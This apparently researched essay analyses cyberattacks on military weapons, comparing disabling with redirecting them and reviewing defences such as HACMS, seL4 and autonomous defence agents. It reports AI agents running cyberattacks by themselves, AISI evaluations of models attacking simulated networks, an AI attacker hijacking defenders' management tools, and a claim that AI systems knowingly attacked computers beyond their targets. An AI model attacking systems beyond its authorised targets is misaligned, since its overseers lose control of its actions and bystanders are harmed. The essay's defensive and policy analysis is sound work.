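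It is less clear how much of this has reached weapons. During the last phase of HACMS, researchers studied how to use its tools in small ground robots, driverless military trucks, satellites and networked weapon systems. Each study produced a report, and some included a working demonstration on part of a system. Fisher records in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Congress then told the Pentagon to study the HACMS methods. DARPA started a follow-on programme, PROVERS. A presentation by Collins Aerospace (2024) quotes the agency's director, Stefanie Tompkins, as saying that enough of the technology is "ready for real-world use".

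DARPA says the tools have gone to parts of the US government and to defence and commercial companies. Heiser (2026) writes that security- and safety-critical systems already use seL4, but practical obstacles remain. Neither gives an example of a weapon in service that uses this technology. A public test on a fielded weapon, with a red team as well informed as the one in HACMS, would be much better evidence than a list of customers.

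### Software agents that hunt intruders

Separation contains an intruder but does not remove it. The quadcopter kept flying after the attack but lost its camera software. Researchers in a NATO working group proposed a different defence, in which software agents aboard a weapon would find and destroy malware.

Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, argue that future weapons will often operate without a reliable link or a security expert nearby, and that people would react too slowly anyway. If malware on an isolated drone started sending false commands to its engine, an autonomous defence agent would detect the problem by comparing the drone's behaviour with patterns it had learned. It would draw up several responses, such as restarting the infected program or restoring a clean copy, and choose one by weighing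 cost, speed and risk. It would also learn from the result and report to human operators when it could.

An enemy would have good reason to attack the agent first, and Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, call the agents "the first target of enemy malware". They want the agents to hide, resist attacks and check whether other agents are friendly. If an agent could not be saved, the 2018 design would allow it to destroy itself, which would leave the weapon without its defender.

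The greater danger is that an attacker might use the agent. To repair a weapon's software, the agent needs permission to stop and change other programs, and an intruder who took it over would gain the same powers. Even without taking it over, an intruder might get the agent to shut down a healthy engine controller by making the controller look infected. If the agent learns during operations, an enemy could also plant data that teaches it the wrong lesson.

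Théron and Kott answer that any drawback must be weighed against the deaths and destruction an enemy could cause if there were no agent. That is a reasonable argument for a weapon that would otherwise be defenceless, but it does not show that an agent would do more good than harm. They listed 12 unsolved technical challenges, including testing and certification. They expected everyday military use to be at least 10 to 15 years away, or 2029 at the earliest, whereas HACMS had already flown its defence on a real helicopter under attack.

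Designers could combine the two approaches by putting an agent in its own seL4 compartment and allowing it to restart the camera but not to access the flight controls. A hijacked agent could then do little more than disable the camera. But even a working agent could not help if malware was in the flight controls.

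## Soft damage and hard damage compared

DARPA's red team could have crashed the original Little Bird or sent it somewhere else. In a war, an attacker with that much access to an enemy weapon would have to choose between disabling it and trying to turn it on its owners. Disabling it is easier but not always better for the attacker, because one strike on the owners' troops could do far more harm than a disabled computer.

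### Two forecasts

In their 2021 essay *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems*, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Tarah Wheeler expected attackers mostly to disable military systems. They wrote that hacked self-driving trucks would "casually roll off roads or into water" and sit there until someone repaired them, rather than run over friendly soldiers. Many guns would switch off and stay off, but they would not be retargeted at the White House. Bases would lose power, data and communications.

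The essay also covers hard damage. Schneier and Wheeler expect enemies to hijack drones in flight and send boats the wrong way. They think the effects of an attack could range from a tank engine that won't start to a missile retargeted in mid-air. They call the missile example sophisticated but do not estimate how often anyone could manage it.

The evidence cited from real operations is thin. It consists of the 2007 raid on Syria, where the hack remains conjecture, and Trident Juncture, a 2018 NATO exercise that Russian GPS jamming disrupted. Neither involved a redirected weapon.

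Paul Scharre was more worried about hard damage. In *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, written for Defense One in 2015, he argued that a software flaw could ground a fighter aircraft, but an enemy would find it very hard to take control with a pilot in the cockpit. To fly a remotely piloted drone, the enemy would have to build a working copy of its controls. With an autonomous weapon, the enemy would only have to change its general instructions, and the weapon would carry them out on its own.

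A pilot doesn't fully protect against hacking, because an intruder could still put a false target on the cockpit display. But Scharre's comparison explains how Schneier and Wheeler could be right about most attacks on today's weapons but too optimistic about future ones.

### The cases side by side

The table uses the scale of five effects, from watching to choosing a new target. The first twelve rows list real or alleged enemy interference. The remaining rows list tests and suspected weaknesses, then incidents with no known attacker.

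| Case | Highest effect reached | Access needed | Damage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from US drones in Iraq, acknowledged 2009 | Watching | A receiver near an unencrypted signal | None directly | Strong |
| Russian drone operators' accounts, 2025–26 | Watching | Operators' accounts | None directly | Fair; one source, with some physical support |
| Ukraine's Delta software, 2022 | None, according to Ukraine | Malware on users' computers | None known | Ukrainian officials' account |
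| Captured Hornet drone, 2026 | Watching | The drone's computer | None known | Weak; a Russian developer's claim |
| Russian drone firmware projects, 2024 and 2025 | Blocking | An internet connection in 2024, the update servers in 2025 | Soft | Fair; the extent in 2024 is disputed |
| Russia's Starlink terminals, 2026 | Blocking | The network operator's cooperation | Soft | Strong |
| Relay stations in Belarus, 2026 | Blocking | A way to destroy the stations | Soft | Fair; Ukrainian officials confirmed it |
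| Syrian air defences, 2007 | Blocking, or false radar pictures | Jammers and bombs, or entry into the network | Soft | Strong for the raid, weak for the hack |
| Malware in captured Ukrainian drones | Degrading | Malware installed before capture | Soft | Weak; Russian complaints and a video |
| RQ-170 in Iran, 2011 | Diverting, if Iran is right | Transmitters within range | Soft | Disputed |
| Russian Mavic drone | Diverting | Radio equipment within range | Soft | Fair; the video came from the Russian side |
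| Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states and Finland, 2026 | Blocking or diverting | Transmitters within range | Mostly soft; hard where interference made a drone hit property | Strong for the crashes, weak for deliberate aiming |
| Red team tests that GAO reviewed, 2012–17 | Degrading; full control of an unnamed system | Network access, often with weak passwords | None (tests) | Strong, but without named weapons |
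| University of Texas drone, 2012 | Diverting | A transmitter about 600 metres away | None (test) | Strong |
| Original HACMS aircraft | Diverting | Six weeks with documents and source code | None (test) | Strong |
| Backdoors in military recognition models | Degrading | The training pictures | None (laboratory) | Strong for the experiment, none for combat |
| NGC2 prototype, 2025 | None known | A user account or a flawed application | None known | Strong for the flaws, no known intruder |
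| Claude on classified networks, 2026 | None known | Control over a new version of the model | None known | No court found tampering |
| Patriot in 2003, the Gettysburg in 2024 | No known attacker | – | Friendly fire | Strong; official investigations |
| American aircraft over Kuwait and near Hormuz, 2026 | No known attacker | – | Friendly fire | Preliminary |
| Tower 22 in 2024, Zaporizhzhia in 2026 | No known interference | – | Enemy strikes | Strong for the deaths, weaker for the drone's autonomy |

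No case reaches the last step on the scale, choosing a new target. Among the twelve cases of real or alleged interference, only the Baltic case may include hard damage, and it needed less access than most. The deepest known intrusion of the war in Ukraine, into the servers of the "1001" firmware project, caused only soft damage.

The friendly fire deaths all occurred in incidents with no known attacker. Weapons can hit their own side when a crew or a computer misidentifies something, but nobody has publicly shown that an enemy can make this happen on demand.

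The table can't provide a probability because its cases are not a representative sample, and one row may cover dozens of drones while another covers a single quadcopter.

### Why redirecting a weapon is harder

An attacker can disable a weapon without understanding it well, because complex machines can fail in many ways. In tests that GAO reviewed, a simple network scan shut down parts of some weapons. There are far fewer ways to make a weapon hit a particular place, so the attacker has to know how it stores a target, what its software will reject and how it will react to a changed target.

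An attacker who can enter a new target still has to get past the checks on identification and arming. The attacker can disable the weapon by making just one essential part fail, but has to keep every essential part working to redirect it.

Hard damage is also more difficult to time, because a redirected launcher does such damage only if friendly troops, allies or civilians are within reach, while one that will not start is useless throughout the battle. Nor can the attacker easily rehearse it, since a missile battery that turns towards its own headquarters will be noticed immediately, whereas a failed attempt to shut down a computer may look like an ordinary crash.

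An article in The Conversation notes that cyberattacks rarely have direct physical effects and names Stuxnet as an exception. This computer virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's machinery, and even then they only made it break. The article also asserts that cyberattacks could turn automated weapons against their own armies, but gives no example.

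### An invented example

Suppose an attacker has a 0.2 chance of getting into a drone's control system and a 0.5 chance of then staying hidden until the battle. An attempt to disable the drone works with a chance of 0.8:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8 per cent

To redirect the drone, the attacker must understand it well enough to give it a new target (0.3), pass its identification and arming checks (0.2), and act when friendly troops are within reach (0.5):

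0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.003, or 0.3 per cent

Disabling the drone is about 27 times as likely to work as redirecting it. For an attacker who cares only about average harm, redirecting makes sense only if a strike on the owner's side would do at least 27 times as much harm as losing the drone.

A cheap drone could well do more harm if it is turned against its own side than if it is disabled. A strike on a headquarters could easily do 27 times as much harm as the loss of one Hornet. For an air defence battery that protects a city, a shutdown may be worse. If the battery shuts down during a raid, hundreds of people may die, while one misdirected missile might hit a single aircraft.

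Better access alone does not change the ratio, because both calculations include the chances of getting in and staying hidden. If the attacker's chance of getting in doubled to 0.4, both results would double, to 16 and 0.6 per cent, and the ratio would stay at 27.

The comparison changes for a weapon that selects its own targets. If, following Scharre's argument, it is easier to change such a weapon's search area than to fly it by hand, the chance of giving it a new target might rise from 0.3 to 0.5. Without a person to approve the strike, the chance of passing the checks might rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Redirecting would then work 1.25 per cent of the time, and the ratio would fall to 6.4. If the weapon also carries six missiles and nobody can stop it, redirecting it may do more harm on average than disabling it.

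Suppose seven drones share a flaw that lets one attack reach them all, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being near friendly troops. The chance that at least one is near them is 1 − 0.5⁷, or more than 99 per cent.

| Weapons under attack | Chance of disabling them | Chance of at least one strike on the owner's side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with human approval | 8% | 0.3% | 27 |
| One that selects its own targets | 8% | 1.25% | 6.4 |
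| Seven with a shared flaw and human approval | 8% | 0.6% | 13 |
| Seven with a shared flaw that select their own targets | 8% | 2.5% | 3.2 |

A shared flaw lets the attacker disable seven drones instead of one, or redirect them and expect seven times as many wrong strikes. Because both grow sevenfold, the flaw does not make redirecting more attractive on average. But if one friendly fire incident is enough for the attacker's purpose, the chance of at least one matters more than the average, and the shared flaw roughly doubles that chance.

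These figures only illustrate the reasoning. The real probabilities would also depend on one another, because a team skilled enough to get in unnoticed has probably studied the weapon and would have a better than 0.3 chance of succeeding at the next step.

### What the attacker stands to gain or lose

Attackers can lose their access after any visible attack, so the hackers who watched Russian drone operators had good reason to leave the drones alone. A strike on friendly troops is especially likely to be investigated, although investigators may blame the crew if they find no altered code.

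An attack may also use up the flaw it exploits, because the owner can fix the flaw once it is known. Attackers may now be less reluctant to use up flaws. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google counted 22 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. But the count does not show how many of those flaws were in weapons. A flaw in a missile system would be harder to replace, so an attacker has a reason to save it for an attack that will probably work. In the invented example, an attacker who is already inside and hidden has a 0.8 chance of disabling the drone but only a 0.03 chance of redirecting it.

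An attacker who relies on surprise also has more reason to disable weapons than to turn them against their own side. Commanders planning an air raid need the enemy's radars off at a particular time, and they would not risk their pilots on a 3 per cent chance that a missile battery will fire at its own side. Jamming can serve the same purpose without using up a software flaw, so the attacker can repeat it the next night.

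The main argument for redirecting a weapon rather than disabling it is that the owner may stop trusting its other weapons. If an army grounded 500 weapons for two weeks after one of them hit its own troops, it would lose 7,000 days of use. If one weapon were disabled for a week, it would lose seven. Redirecting would therefore do 1,000 times as much harm, far more than the 27 times that the example requires. The attacker might not need to hack anything, since it could claim responsibility for an ordinary accident and leave the owner to prove otherwise.

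The Baltic incidents are the best available evidence on trust, and that evidence is mixed. Ukrinform's *Ukraine has intel Russia sending drones toward Baltic states and Finland* reports Ukraine's claim that Russia wanted to use the crashes in information operations. If that was the plan, it partly worked, because the dispute over the drones helped bring down Latvia's government. But *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, found that Baltic governments stressed Russia's responsibility rather than Ukraine's.

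Russia claimed that the Baltic states had opened their airspace to Ukraine, but this persuaded few of their allies. Germany's foreign minister called it "absurd", according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says* (2026). DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026) found that the claim was more successful outside Europe. A friendly fire incident may therefore do less harm to an alliance if its members already suspect the enemy of causing it.

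### Do AI agents make the later steps cheaper?

AI agents can now carry out some cyberattacks by themselves. In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish without a human. According to Otto, the system monitored security fixes to widely used software, identified the flaw each fix closed, then wrote and launched an attack on computers that had not installed the fix. Its apparent targets were French websites, which have no arming checks.

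Such tools are fast, but Google found that they leave obvious traces. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most did not work. People still do some of the decisive work. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a campaign in which an AI agent found targets and began attacks unaided, but the confirmed damage came from manual hacking.

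Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, come closer to physical machinery. The institute built two simulated networks for AI models to attack. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts but got stuck in the ordinary office part of "Cooling Tower". *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month later, reports that a newer version of the model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three.

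Both networks were small, contained no weapons, and had nobody defending them. The model started with access and was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence of whether it could stay hidden. But they show how quickly AI is improving at long attacks, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders on two simulated networks, ten times on each. On a company network where an intruder could move around easily, the attackers won every time. On a "military" network, which represented the offices of a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attackers never won. Firewalls and separate network segments mostly kept them at the edge, even when they tried more than 80,000 passwords.

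This supports separating systems, as HACMS did with its aircraft, but each attack lasted only about five and a half hours. In earlier work on the same networks, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take the military network and four to take the company network. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating their scans. A patient enemy could return with new approaches or a better model. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplied one of the defending models.

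In eight of the ten company runs, the attackers took over a tool that the defenders used to manage their computers and sent their own commands through it. This turned the defenders' own system against them on a small scale. It worked because the tool already had permission to control the other machines, and an army's update server has similar powers.

AI may help most with understanding the weapon. AISI's shorter tasks include reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its original code. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the models it tested next did even better. An enemy with a captured drone could use such a model to find where the drone's software stores targets.

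*Forewarned is Forearmed*, a 2025 survey of AI agents in cyberattacks, describes how an agent positioned between a drone and its ground station might learn to imitate their messages and change commands. The survey gives no real-world example, and a drone that checks each message with a secret key would reject the imitations, however realistic.

In the invented example, suppose AI doubles the chance of getting in to 0.4 and the chance of understanding the weapon to 0.6, but its noisy methods lower the chance of staying hidden to 0.3. Disabling then works 9.6 per cent of the time instead of 8, and redirecting works 0.72 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as before. As long as the checks held, disabling would still be about 13 times as likely to work as redirecting, down from 27 times.

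### The US Army's plan for AI attackers

An agent could also help with timing by waiting inside an isolated network and acting without outside instructions. The US Army wants something close to this. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command programme for agents that find their own way through enemy computer systems and "neutralize" targets. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Army had chosen a bid by 20 October.

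The Army's explanation of "neutralize" suggests that it mainly wants soft damage. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) quotes a document for contractors, obtained by The Intercept, that gives examples such as disabling a threat, completely or temporarily, and deleting it. The examples don't include taking over an enemy's weapon and firing it. The list may be incomplete, and the Army is very unlikely to describe its most secret methods to every bidder.

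The agents might also damage the wrong systems. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told The Intercept that AI systems had already knowingly attacked computers other than their targets. Stuxnet, which had far less freedom to choose its path, also infected computers outside the Iranian plant. An agent that strayed into an ally's network could do the kind of damage its owner had meant for the enemy. The head of Army Cyber Command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the command was constantly refining human oversight of AI (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). The command did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing accidental damage.

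### Which damage the proposed remedies would prevent

Schneier and Wheeler want armed forces to hold war games in which essential systems fail at random. If a unit's map goes blank without warning, the soldiers learn to fight without it. These exercises prepare them for soft damage but do little to prepare them for hard damage, where the map keeps working but shows wrong information.

But Schneier and Wheeler also want some systems in these games to be "subverted". An umpire could secretly move a friendly company on the map and see whether anyone checks before the artillery fires. This would teach crews to question a screen that looks normal, which the Patriot crew's training in 2003 had not taught them to do. If the umpire did this too often, crews might hesitate over real missiles, so the false pictures would have to be rare.

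They would also invite civilians, who may think of attacks that officers would not. After a NATO cyber exercise in 2020, Wheeler asked how outside researchers could help test the simulated networks NATO uses to train its cyber defenders. Wheeler was told that including civilians would be a "welcome thought experiment".

Backup methods mostly limit soft damage. A paper map, a voice radio or a gun that a crew can aim by hand lets a unit keep fighting when its computers fail. The map and radio can also prevent hard damage if the crew uses them to check the computers' information while the computers still seem to work. Soldiers who take out the map only when the screen goes dark will not notice errors that the screen showed earlier.

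The essay's other main proposal is to put security requirements into contracts and stop buying insecure weapons, even though secure ones may cost much more. This could reduce both kinds of damage, because an attacker who cannot get in can cause neither. Schneier and Wheeler see some progress and write that compliance rose from 0 to 40 per cent between GAO's reports of 2018 and 2021. That is too generous, because the 40 per cent counts as compliant the two contracts that GAO could not fully judge, and the 2018 report did not measure the same thing.

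They also want the Pentagon to meet the standard it sets for its suppliers, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, and to make that standard stricter. The certification mainly covers how well companies protect sensitive information on their own networks. Protecting that information may help more against hard damage than soft damage, since an attacker needs detailed design information to redirect a weapon but can often disable one without it.

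A contract could also deal with hard damage directly. Besides asking for a secure weapon, the army could require that a red team controlling one operator's terminal be unable to make the weapon fire at a friendly position. The supplier would then have to build a check that does not depend on that terminal, and the army could refuse to pay if the red team got past it.
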